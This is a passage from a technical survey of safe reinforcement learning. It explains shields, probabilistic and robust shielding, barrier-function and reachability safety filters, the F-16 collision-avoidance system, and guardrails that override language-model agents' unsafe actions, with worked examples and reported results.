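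The shield also needs a finite model of the plant. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano et al., 2022) gives one in whole litres. An open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres a second and a closed one lets in nothing, while users draw off 0 or 1. Each second, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 or 1 if it is closed. The shield needs only these possible changes, not their probabilities. The model leaves out the heater because it has no effect on the rule.

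### Removing the losing states

The automaton and the model together define a *safety game*. At each turn, the controller picks a valve setting and the environment picks the flows. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. A state is *winning* if the controller can avoid the error forever from there, whatever the flows are. Alshiekh and colleagues' version has 602 states, including one that stands for all violations and one for all behaviour outside the model.

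To find the winning states, a program starts with every state that is not itself a violation. It then removes each state in which every permitted setting could lead to a violation or to a state already removed, and repeats this until nothing changes. For the whole-litre tank, this takes three rounds:

1. If the valve has been open for 1 or 2 seconds, it must stay open. At 98 or 99 litres the level could then reach 100, so these four states go. If the valve has been closed for 1 or 2 seconds and the level is 1 litre, the tank could run dry, so these two go as well.
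2. If the valve has been open for 1 second and the level is 96 or 97, the next state could be one of those removed in the first round. The same is true at 2 litres if the valve has been closed for 1 second. Three more states go.
3. Every remaining state has at least one setting that leads only to remaining states, so the program stops.

The remaining states form the safe set from the opening section, computed exactly for this model.

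The shield permits a setting only if every possible result is a winning state. Suppose the valve has been closed for long enough to change. At 93 litres, opening it gives at most 95 litres after a second, which is a winning state. At 94 it could give 96, which the second round removed, so the shield forbids opening above 93. By the same reasoning, it forbids closing below 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same limits for their shield. A check that covered only the next second would allow the valve to open at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow in the second after that.

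### Before or after the learner chooses

A *pre-emptive* shield gives the learner a list of permitted actions before each choice. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the list contains only "closed". A *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose any action and replaces unsafe choices, so if the learner tries to open the valve at 95 litres, the valve stays closed. Pre-emptive shields require a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions, whereas post-posed shields work with any learning algorithm and also with a policy that has finished training.

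With a post-posed shield, the designer has to decide what reward to give the learner for a proposed action that the shield replaced. A penalty teaches the learner to stop proposing the action without a violation having to occur. If the proposed action instead receives the reward that its replacement earned, the learner may keep proposing it. Neither choice makes the policy safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The learner can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield selects the first safe one.

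Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded car never crashed, whereas the unshielded one was still hitting walls at the end of training. On the tank, two standard algorithms found the best policy with or without a shield, but considerably sooner with one. The shield made no difference to the learner's score in Seaquest. In the grid worlds, learning was faster with a shield partly because the learner updated its estimates for two to four actions, instead of one, whenever the shield rejected an action. The paper shows these results as learning curves and gives no violation counts.

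### The guarantee and its assumption

A shielded system always obeys the rule, during training and afterwards, whatever the learner does, provided that the run starts in a winning state and the plant never does anything the model excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, since it blocks an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model could then force a violation.

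The model may include behaviour that never happens, which only makes the shield more cautious, but if it leaves out behaviour that does happen, the shield may permit unsafe actions. For example, if the inflow can reach 3 litres a second and the model leaves this out, the shield may let the controller open the valve at 93 litres, and the level can then rise to 96, 99 and 102. The construction also counts any run that departs from the model as a win for the controller, so the shield permits every action after such a departure.

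### When every action carries some risk

On a slippery floor a robot may have no action that is certain to be safe, and the shield described so far would have no winning states. A *probabilistic shield* therefore uses a model with probabilities and permits actions whose risk is low enough. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

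risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where V(s′) is the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from the next state s′. The shield permits a if its risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it permits the least risky ones.

They tested this in MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds, on a path beside lava where the agent slips with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, shielded learners reached a high reward early and rarely fell in. The unshielded learner also ended up with a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

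The threshold limits each action separately, and the formula assumes that the policy will act as safely as possible afterwards. But the policy can take another permitted risk at the next step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) contains an example with three stages. Each of the first two offers a safe route and a shortcut that fails 10% of the time, and the last has an unavoidable 10% chance of failure. Taking either shortcut and acting safely afterwards gives a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%, so a shield with a threshold of 20% permits both. A policy that takes both fails in 27.1% of runs.

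### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The water-tank shield makes every policy safe and does not change policies that were already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any permitted failure probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are plants on which no shield can do both.

Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss. After either result, the policy can act safely or choose certain failure, and its overall probability of failure must not exceed 50%. A policy that fails after only one of the two results meets this limit, but one that fails after both does not. If the coin lands heads and the policy chooses to fail, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done after tails. A shield that blocks this choice interferes with a policy that fails only after heads, which is safe. A shield that allows it must block failure after tails, and so interferes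 with the equally safe policy that fails only after tails.

Heck and colleagues therefore build *saturated* shields, which guarantee the limit but would break it if they permitted any additional policy. The program checks recorded choices one at a time and permits each only if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. It can use an existing log, or start with a strict shield and extend it between runs. Extending the shield during a run can break the guarantee. In the coin example, the shield could then permit failure after heads in one run and after tails in another, so every run would fail.

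The table shows the results for a simulated delivery drone whose policy had been trained without regard to safety, with a limit of 20%.

| Shield | Failure probability | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| No avoidable risk allowed | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on the risk added by each action | 24.0% | about 100% |
| Saturated, extended between runs | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Saturated, built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |

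Here the per-action limit had almost no effect, and the shield that allowed no avoidable risk blocked four out of five actions. The constructed shields are approximations that approach saturation as they process more data. They also depend on the order of the data, because permitting one risky choice early can rule out a more useful one later.

### A risk budget and uncertain probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the coin-toss problem by requiring more information from the learner. Their shield tracks a *violation budget*, the highest probability of failure allowed for the rest of the run. Whenever the learner acts, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these must not exceed the current budget. Before the coin toss, the learner could assign 100% to heads and 0% to tails,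 or the reverse. It can therefore follow a policy that fails after one of the results, but not one that fails after both. Unlike SafeVLA's budget for average cost, this budget constrains every choice as the learner makes it.

In the three-stage example, the run starts with a budget of 20%. A failure counts as 100%, so after the first shortcut the remaining budget b must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9b ≤ 0.2, which gives b ≤ 11.1%. The second shortcut needs 19%, so the shield forbids it.

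The shield is also *robust*, meaning it takes a range for each transition probability and assumes the worst values within those ranges. The ranges come from sampling. If an action causes no slip in 100 trials, a simple estimate of the slip probability is 0, but a 95% confidence interval extends to 3.6%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits meets the limit if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. A 95% confidence level for the whole model thus gives at least 95% confidence in the guarantee. They also prove that, under further conditions on the model, the best shielded policy earns nearly as much reward as the best safe one, and the gap closes as the ranges narrow.

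In experiments that included versions of Pacman, shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety when there were few samples, although their rewards were often high. The robust shields met the required level, but with very small samples the ranges were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed. Each safety measurement used only 15 test runs, so the proof is stronger evidence for the robust shields than the experiments are.

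### Looking far enough ahead

A shield may calculate risk over only a limited number of future steps, called the lookahead. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) measures how the lookahead affects reward and safety. The shield is given the possible transitions but estimates their probabilities during training, and it recomputes the permitted actions every 1,000 runs. It normally permits an action if a policy could then avoid failure over the lookahead with at least 95% probability.

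In the crossroads task, the agent chooses one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but can end in an accident. In the gravity task, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, and the later ones are more dangerous. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions.

| Lookahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs |
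|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 25 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a lookahead of 75 steps, the crossroads shield was useless because it permitted the dangerous road at the only moment when the agent could have chosen the other. At 100 steps it prevented every accident, but the agent lost almost half its reward. On the gravity task, each increase in lookahead made runs safer but reduced the reward. Imprecise probabilities also reduced the reward there. The agent earned 19.86 with 4.5% of runs unsafe when the shield used the true probabilities, compared with 8.27 and 4.0% of runs unsafe when it used the learned shield with a lookahead of 100.

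The 95% requirement did not hold for whole runs. In an aircraft task, 8.3% of the final policy's runs were unsafe. In that task, the shield mostly used its fallback, which permits the actions closest to the safest one when none is safe enough. During training, the learner took a random action at 5% of steps, and the shield could not block it. Without these random actions, an overcautious early shield could prevent the learner from collecting the data needed to relax the restrictions.

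### Wrong models and large ones

These proofs all rely on a model, and many plants don't have one. Waga and colleagues build one during training. A program records the sequences of actions and results, merges states that seem to behave alike, and regularly computes a new shield from the resulting automaton. Merging lets the shield block some dangerous actions that the learner has never tried. The program treats actions it has no evidence about as safe so that the learner can explore.

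The safety proof therefore applies only once the learned model covers everything the plant can do, and until then the learner has to make mistakes. The shield reduced the number of training runs with undesired behaviour by about 77% in a car-racing task, but only by 20% in a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot. In that grid world, 73% of the final policies' test runs were free of undesired behaviour, compared with 80% for policies trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield blocked some useful exploration.

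The other objection is that the number of states multiplies with every component that the rule connects. One tank has about 600 states, so ten tanks that share a water supply could have 600¹⁰, or about 6 × 10²⁷. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that their tool lists every state and therefore suits only small problems. Engineers can reduce the number of states by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. For example, the shield for the simulated car in the 2017 experiments needed data only on which walls were within 60 pixels. But building a simplified model takes expertise, and a mistake in it invalidates the guarantee.

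Some shields evaluate actions during operation, and only for states the system could soon reach, instead of computing the whole table. Heck and colleagues describe this approach as relying on a finite lookahead, so it can miss dangers like the one at the crossroads, where the accident may come long after the choice that led to it.

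## Safety filters on continuous systems, during training and in use

A shield needs a finite list of states, but the position and speed of a car or an aircraft vary continuously. A safety filter does a similar job on the continuous system itself, checking each action the policy proposes and replacing any that would leave the system unable to avoid failure. Engineers can run a filter during training as well as afterwards. Oh and colleagues proved that, in the long run, training with a perfect filter does not make the finished policy worse at its task, although many had suspected that constant overrides would. Real filters are imperfect, and some of their flaws do affect learning.

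### Three kinds of filter

A *control barrier function*, h(x), is zero or positive in the states the system may occupy and negative elsewhere. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, write the plant as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the change without control and g(x) is the effect of the action u. The filter accepts u if

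∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes under that action. The function α is increasing and zero at zero, and is often a positive constant times h. In that case, h can fall by at most a fixed fraction of its current value per second, so it can approach zero but not cross it. If the proposed action fails the test, the filter uses the closest action that passes.

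A robot is driving towards a wall at speed v, with d metres left and brakes that can slow it by at most 2 m/s². The obvious choice, h = d, does not guarantee that the robot can stop in time. With α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5d, which permits 10 m/s at 20 metres. The robot needs 25 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the wall.

A valid barrier has to include the stopping distance. Let h = d − v²/4, the distance that would remain after full braking. For an acceleration a, h changes at the rate −v − va/2, and the condition simplifies to a ≤ h/v − 2. The table shows what happens at 4 m/s when the policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s².

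| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 16 m | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 10 m | 6 m | −0.5 m/s² | −0.5 m/s² |
| 4 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² | −2 m/s² |

The filter brakes gently at first and fully only at the edge of the safe set. Full braking always passes the test while h is at least zero, so the filter always has at least one permitted action.

A *predictive filter* instead simulates the proposed action for one step in a model of the plant, then simulates a backup policy for a fixed time. If the simulated run reaches a state known to be safe, such as a standstill, the filter permits the action. Otherwise it executes the backup policy, which the previous check has shown to work from the current state.

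Suppose the robot checks once a second and its backup is full braking. If it is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, accelerating at 1 m/s² for a second would take it 4.5 metres forward and raise its speed to 5 m/s. It would then need 6.25 metres to stop, for a total of 10.75 metres, so the filter brakes. At 11 metres it would permit the same request. A weaker backup makes the filter more cautious. If the backup braked at only 1 m/s², the filter would block the request anywhere within 17 metres of the wall.

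*Reachability* filters compute the maximal safe set itself. They use the same value that ShieldVLA's critic estimates, which is the smallest future safety margin under the safest possible behaviour. For the braking robot, this value is d − v²/4, the same as the barrier function above. Most plants have no such formula, so a program has to solve an equation over a grid of states. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit of that approach at six continuous state variables, so larger systems need neural network approximations.

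### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a filter with a backup plan for more than a decade. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. Hobbs and colleagues classify Auto GCAS as a design that switches to a backup controller rather than gradually modifying the pilot's commands.

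The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. One of the pilots was a trainee who lost consciousness under high g-forces, as Thuloweit describes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. According to the laboratory, 75% of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, and Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. The 98% is what the system should be able to prevent, and the counts of saves leave out any crashes it failed to prevent.

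Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. A filter that often interrupted pilots without reason would itself be a hazard. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

Auto GCAS supervises a human pilot. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which describes barrier functions on an experimental F-16, points out that the same principle can also be used to supervise complex flight controllers whose safety is hard to verify.

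### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues' theorem concerns a filter that intervenes exactly when it has to. Let Ω* be the maximal safe set. In a state s, an action is safe if every state that could follow it is also in Ω*. A *perfect filter* φ takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action to execute. It meets two conditions:

1. Whatever the policy proposes, φ(s, a) is a safe action.
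2. If the proposed action is already safe, φ(s, a) = a.

The *filtered decision problem* is the task the learner faces when the filter is on. The learner may propose any action, but the next state and the reward depend on the action the filter executes. The learner needs no information about the filter.

Suppose that in some state the robot can accelerate, coast or brake, and only accelerating is unsafe. Coasting can lead to a total reward of 8 and braking to 5. The table shows the reward for each proposed action under three filters.

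| Proposal | Perfect filter that brakes instead | Perfect filter that coasts instead | Overcautious filter that always brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Coast | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Brake | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best available | 8 | 8 | 5 |

With either perfect filter, the learner can still achieve the best safe result, 8. The overcautious filter is just as safe but doesn't meet the second condition, and the learner can never get more than 5.

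The general proof compares two equations for the best achievable total reward, V. In the filtered problem,

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where r is the reward, γ is a discount factor below 1 and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state after the executed action. For a learner restricted to safe actions in the original problem, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

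The first condition ensures that φ(s, a) is always safe. The second ensures that every safe action can be executed, because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged. As a ranges over all actions, φ(s, a) therefore ranges over exactly the safe ones, so both maximums are over the same set. Since γ is below 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so the best filtered policy achieves the same return as the best safe policy. Similarly, if a policy's return is within ε of the best in the filtered problem, then running it through the same filter gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's.

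The theorem also guarantees that if every training run starts in Ω*, none leaves it. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards and unchanging dynamics also converges on the filtered problem under the same conditions, such as enough exploration. The theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes. The benchmark is the best safe policy, so a policy allowed to crash could still earn more reward. As with a shield, the filter has to stay on after training.

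### Training simulated cars with a filter

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a two-wheel-drive robot car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point without touching any of four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle inside a wall that it must not cross. The car's sensors supply 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a grid.

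They therefore trained a neural network to estimate the safety value, and a fallback policy to avoid failure. The *value filter* relied only on the network's estimate. The *rollout filter* simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and permitted the action only if the simulated car came almost to a stop without a violation. Both filters used the fallback whenever they rejected an action.

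Both filters acted on policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Oh and colleagues compared them with SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the run, and with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits violations on average. They trained each method with five random seeds and for the same number of steps, 100,000 for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

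| Method | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout filter | None | Matched or exceeded plain SAC | Highest |
| SAC with value filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | Nearly the same as with the rollout filter | About the same as plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | Most on Circle | High | Below the rollout filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal | Much lower, but caught up with longer training | Very low, and still below the rollout filter after longer training |

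The filters did not reduce performance on either task. On Circle, where fast driving often leads towards the wall, the policy with the rollout filter also learned much faster. Oh and colleagues suggest that blocking unsafe proposals left more of the training data for useful driving. The theorem doesn't cover learning speed, since it only compares the best policies in the two problems. The results are consistent with the theorem but can't confirm it, because nobody computed the best safe policy for these tasks.

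The count of zero violations also covers only the training of the task policy. It excludes any violations during the training of the fallback, which took another 2 million simulated steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policy took. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but would not be on a real car that had to learn its filter from experience.

Neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The rollout filter met the first condition, because it could test every plan in the simulator and a stopped car stays safe. But it rejected any action its own fallback couldn't recover from, even if a better fallback could have, so it may not have met the second. The value filter sometimes permitted unsafe actions because of errors in the network. Oh and colleagues also chose its safety threshold by testing several values and keeping the one with the best returns and fewest violations,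 which probably makes its results look better than they should.

### Robots stuck against an obstacle

A policy trained without the filter may keep proposing the same unsafe action once the filter is added. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this made the system oscillate, or *chatter*. Chen and colleagues describe related failures of barrier filters, which can stop a system in the wrong place, trap it in a repeating cycle or let it drift away without limit, even if the original controller always reached its target.

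A robot can get stuck like this when an obstacle lies directly between it and its goal. Suppose the obstacle is a disc with a radius of 1 metre, centred 2 metres from the goal, and the robot is touching its far side, 3 metres from the goal. The controller steers straight towards the goal. The filter removes any part of the motion that leads into the obstacle, and here all of it does, so the robot stops.

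The controller determines whether the robot stays there. If the controller corrects forward and sideways errors equally strongly, even the slightest displacement to one side makes the robot slide around the disc. If it corrects sideways errors more than three times as strongly as forward ones, it pushes the robot back to the point where it is stuck, so the robot stays safe but never reaches its goal.

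Chen and colleagues address this by tuning the controller and the filter together. They compute the loss from simulated runs with the filter on, penalising distance from the target during each run and at its end. Each update must also keep the controller stable without the filter. In a test with five elliptical obstacles, the original design had three points that attracted and trapped the robot. After training, none of the remaining stopping points was stable, and every sampled run reached the goal. The test only simulated a point moving in a plane, but the results support Oh and colleagues' advice to train with the filter that will be used later.

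### Different proposals, one executed action

Training with the filter on can make different actions indistinguishable to the learner. At 10 metres from the wall, the barrier filter turns a request for 0, 1 or 2 m/s² into the same action, −0.5 m/s². All three requests then get the same reward, so the learner has no evidence that one is closer to a good action than another. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compared two ways of including a filter in training, using filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

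The filter can be part of the environment, as in Oh and colleagues' method. The learner then estimates each proposal's value from the rewards it receives. An accurate estimate is flat across all proposals that lead to the same action, so it gives the learner no direction for improvement. An inaccurate estimate may happen to slope there, which can help.

The filter can also be the last layer of the policy. The learner then estimates the value of executed actions only, and calculates how changing the proposal would change the executed action. For the braking robot, the executed action is min(u, −0.5), whose derivative is zero for every proposal u above −0.5. If the best action were −1, a policy that proposed 1 would get no gradient towards it, however accurate the value estimate.

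Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements have the same best achievable reward. The training updates are also identical for algorithms whose policies choose actions at random and whose value estimates depend only on the state. The arrangements differ when policies are deterministic. Markgraf and colleagues tested deterministic policies on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering past obstacles, and controlling a building's battery and heat pump.

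They also tried remedies. When the filter is part of the environment, the learner can lose reward in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. When the filter is part of the policy, a similar penalty can be added directly to the policy's loss, or a second network can learn to predict future penalties. The table gives average returns, where closer to zero is better. For each remedy, it shows the best result among the settings tried.

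| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy | In environment, with penalty | In policy, with best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy without a remedy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and some training runs did not converge. Adding a remedy made this approach as good as or better than the penalised alternative. The comparison somewhat favours the approach, because the last column shows the best of eight variants and the column before it shows the best of four. The approach also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

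The quadrotor results show that training with a filter does not by itself stop a policy from triggering it. With the filter in the environment and no penalty, the filter overrode an average of 194 actions per run. No policy in the study averaged more than 200 overrides, so the filter was probably intervening at almost every step. The strongest penalty cut the average to 46 and improved the return. On the pendulum, however, the same penalty lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. Oh and colleagues' theorem still holds in these cases, since a policy as good as the best safe one exists, but the learner may have no gradient leading to it.

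Their own filters have even more aliasing, because every unsafe proposal in a given state triggers the same fallback action. Their policies learned well anyway, perhaps because SAC's random exploration also samples safe actions.

### How reliable learned safe sets are

A filter based on a neural network is only as good as the safe set the network has learned. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026) tested this in *VertexCBF* on 15 simulated systems, from a pendulum with two state variables to a quadrotor with 13. VertexCBF is also the last of five methods in Derajić's dissertation of October 2026.

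The safety value is the worst future margin, which cannot exceed the current margin, such as the distance to an obstacle. The network therefore learns only a non-negative amount to subtract from the current margin. The learned safe set cannot include a state that is already a failure, whatever errors the network makes, but it can still include states in which failure has become unavoidable.

The training data come from a search over sequences of extreme actions, such as full braking or full steering to one side. When a system's dynamics are linear in the action, an extreme action is among the safest choices in almost every state, so the search can skip intermediate actions. A second part of the loss measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation that defines the true safety value.

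Training on that equation alone is not enough, because a constant function can satisfy it perfectly. When Derajić and colleagues did this for the pendulum, four of five networks classified no state as safe. The fifth predicted a safe set, but every test run that started in that set failed.

To test a finished network, they sampled states, ran the system from each one using the action the network rated safest, and checked whether the system violated the constraint. The *false-safe rate* is the share of states in the predicted safe set from which the system violated the constraint. The *false-unsafe rate* is the share of states outside that set from which the system stayed safe. The table gives averages over five seeds for some of the systems, including the four with the highest false-safe rates.

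| System | State variables | False-safe | False-unsafe | False-safe, trained on the equation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 0.16% | 2.6% | 88% |
| Bicycle model of a car | 4 | 1.16% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Landing rocket | 7 | 1.17% | 6.0% | 76% |
| Underwater vehicle | 12 | 1.00% | 2.3% | 22% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 1.07% | 10.1% | 5.8% |

No system had an average false-safe rate above 1.2%, but a rate of 1.17% means that about one in 85 states classified as safe led to failure. Over 100 independent starts from such states, the chance of at least one failure would be 69%. The misclassified states probably lie close to the boundary of the safe set, where a policy rewarded for speed will often operate.

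The tests are also easier than real use in some respects. They ran for a limited time on the same equations used in training. The system also always took the action the network rated safest, whereas a filter lets the task policy act until it has to intervene. Derajić and colleagues say they have no formal bound on the network's error, so they recommend large-scale testing after training. The search can overestimate safety if it doesn't look far enough ahead.

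They also put one of the learned filters on a wheeled robot and had one or two pedestrians deliberately walk into its path. The robot avoided a collision in all 10 trials. With so few trials, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. In one run they describe in detail, the safety value dropped slightly below zero, which should never happen under a valid barrier. They attribute this to slipping tyres and delayed, noisy sensing, which the model left out. The robot still avoided contact because, in training, they had made the robot and the pedestrians a few centimetres larger than in reality.

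### A guardrail for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents also use filters, known as *guardrails*. Most block any proposed output they classify as unacceptable. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that blocking isn't always safe, for example if the agent is steering a car towards an obstacle. Their guardrail, ReGuard, also learns what to do instead.

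ReGuard is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, trained by reinforcement learning in simulators. It reads a text description of the situation but is trained on outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. From these outcomes it learns the same kind of safety value as a reachability filter. If the value of the agent's proposed action is positive, the action goes ahead; otherwise ReGuard replaces it with an action of its own. ReGuard needs no access to the agent's weights, so one guardrail can supervise different models.

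In the main test, a car moves at constant speed past obstacles and the model chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The table shows the results when each guardrail did all of the steering.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
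| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, no training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o are old models, so the last two rows don't show how well current models would do. The comparison with the third row is more informative because it supports training on outcomes rather than on another model's evaluation of each action.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter for three Llama models that drove the car. With all three, it gave a higher success rate than any other guardrail. A version of LlamaGuard, a widely used classifier, had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation stopped whenever the classifier detected danger. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the classifier had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash at the next step, and by then recovery was often impossible.

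ReGuard's monitor let through 44% of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail. Pandya and colleagues conclude that ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover. The false-safe rates above measure the same kind of error, but they aren't comparable with the 44% because they are shares of the states judged safe.

The other tests were smaller or easier. In a simulated online shop, the guardrail could remove up to five items to bring a cart under $50. It succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, while untrained Llama models managed four or five. In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver, played by another language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent, they fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering action, so the test mainly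 measured how persuasively it could phrase the advice.

The method depends on a simulator that reports outcomes reliably. A program can easily total a shopping cart or detect a collision, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks people give to agents have no such simulator. Each guardrail also enforces one fixed definition of failure, so a user with different limits would need a new guardrail.

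## Keeping the trained policy itself inside the constraints

The quadrotor policy that triggered its filter at almost every step had not learned to fly safely. Several research groups have tried to build the limits into the policy during training, so that a filter has less to correct. Safe demonstrations alone do not teach a policy to respect the limits. In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two robot policies on demonstrations that always stayed within certain joint limits, and both policies frequently broke those limits.

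The policies were π0.5 and Fast-WAM, which also learns to predict video. They controlled a simulated two-armed robot that lifted a pot, placed a shoe, hung up a mug and put down a cup. Under the same conditions as in training, all 12 arm joints were within their position limits in only 51% of steps for π0.5 and 23% for Fast-WAM. Adding a limit on joint speed lowered these figures to 48% and 20%.

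Many of the violations were probably tiny, because Ma and colleagues set each limit at the lowest or highest value in the demonstrations. Several limits are exactly zero, apparently because the joint rested there, so a command a thousandth of a radian past zero counts as a violation. The experiment shows that a network can exceed limits that all its training data stay within, but it is weak evidence that the robot was in danger.

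### Limits inside the action generator

Both policies use *flow matching*, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them over 10 or 20 steps until they form a plan of future joint positions. ActSafeGuard checks each adjustment d before adding it to the current plan x. If the sum would cross a limit, it multiplies d by

s = min(1, smallest value of (b_i − a_i·x) / (a_i·d)),

where limit i requires a_i·x ≤ b_i, and only limits that d moves towards count.

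Suppose one joint's planned position is 0.8 radians and its limit is 1. The network outputs changes of 0.4 for that joint and 0.3 for a second joint. Only half of the first change fits within the limit, so ActSafeGuard halves both, to 0.2 and 0.15. If the starting numbers are within the limits, every later version of the plan is too, including the one the robot executes.

The same shortening happens in training. Once a limit shortens an adjustment, making the adjustment longer has no effect. For example, if the network outputs 0.4 for both joints, the result is 0.2 and 0.2. Changing the adjustment's direction does affect the result, so the network can still learn how to move along a limit. With a single constrained quantity, there is no direction to change and the gradient is zero, as it was for the braking robot whose filter was its policy's last layer.

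The table compares ActSafeGuard with two corrections that Ma and colleagues applied only at run time. Success rates are averages over the four tasks, with and without the speed limit.

| Enforcement | Steps within the limits | Success, π0.5 | Success, Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20–51% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Nearest permitted plan at each generation step | 100% | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Clipping the finished plan | 100% | 77.0% | 80.6% |
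| ActSafeGuard | 100% | 80.9% | 82.5% |

Simple clipping met the limits just as reliably, but training with the limits gave a higher success rate. The gain over clipping was about four percentage points for π0.5 and two for Fast-WAM, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

When Ma and colleagues blocked the gradient through the scaling factor, π0.5's success rate at placing the shoe under both kinds of limit fell from 98% to 3%. Clipping an ordinarily trained policy gave 90% on the same task, so the limits themselves did not cause the failure. With the gradient blocked, the network had trained with a correction whose effect it could not learn from.

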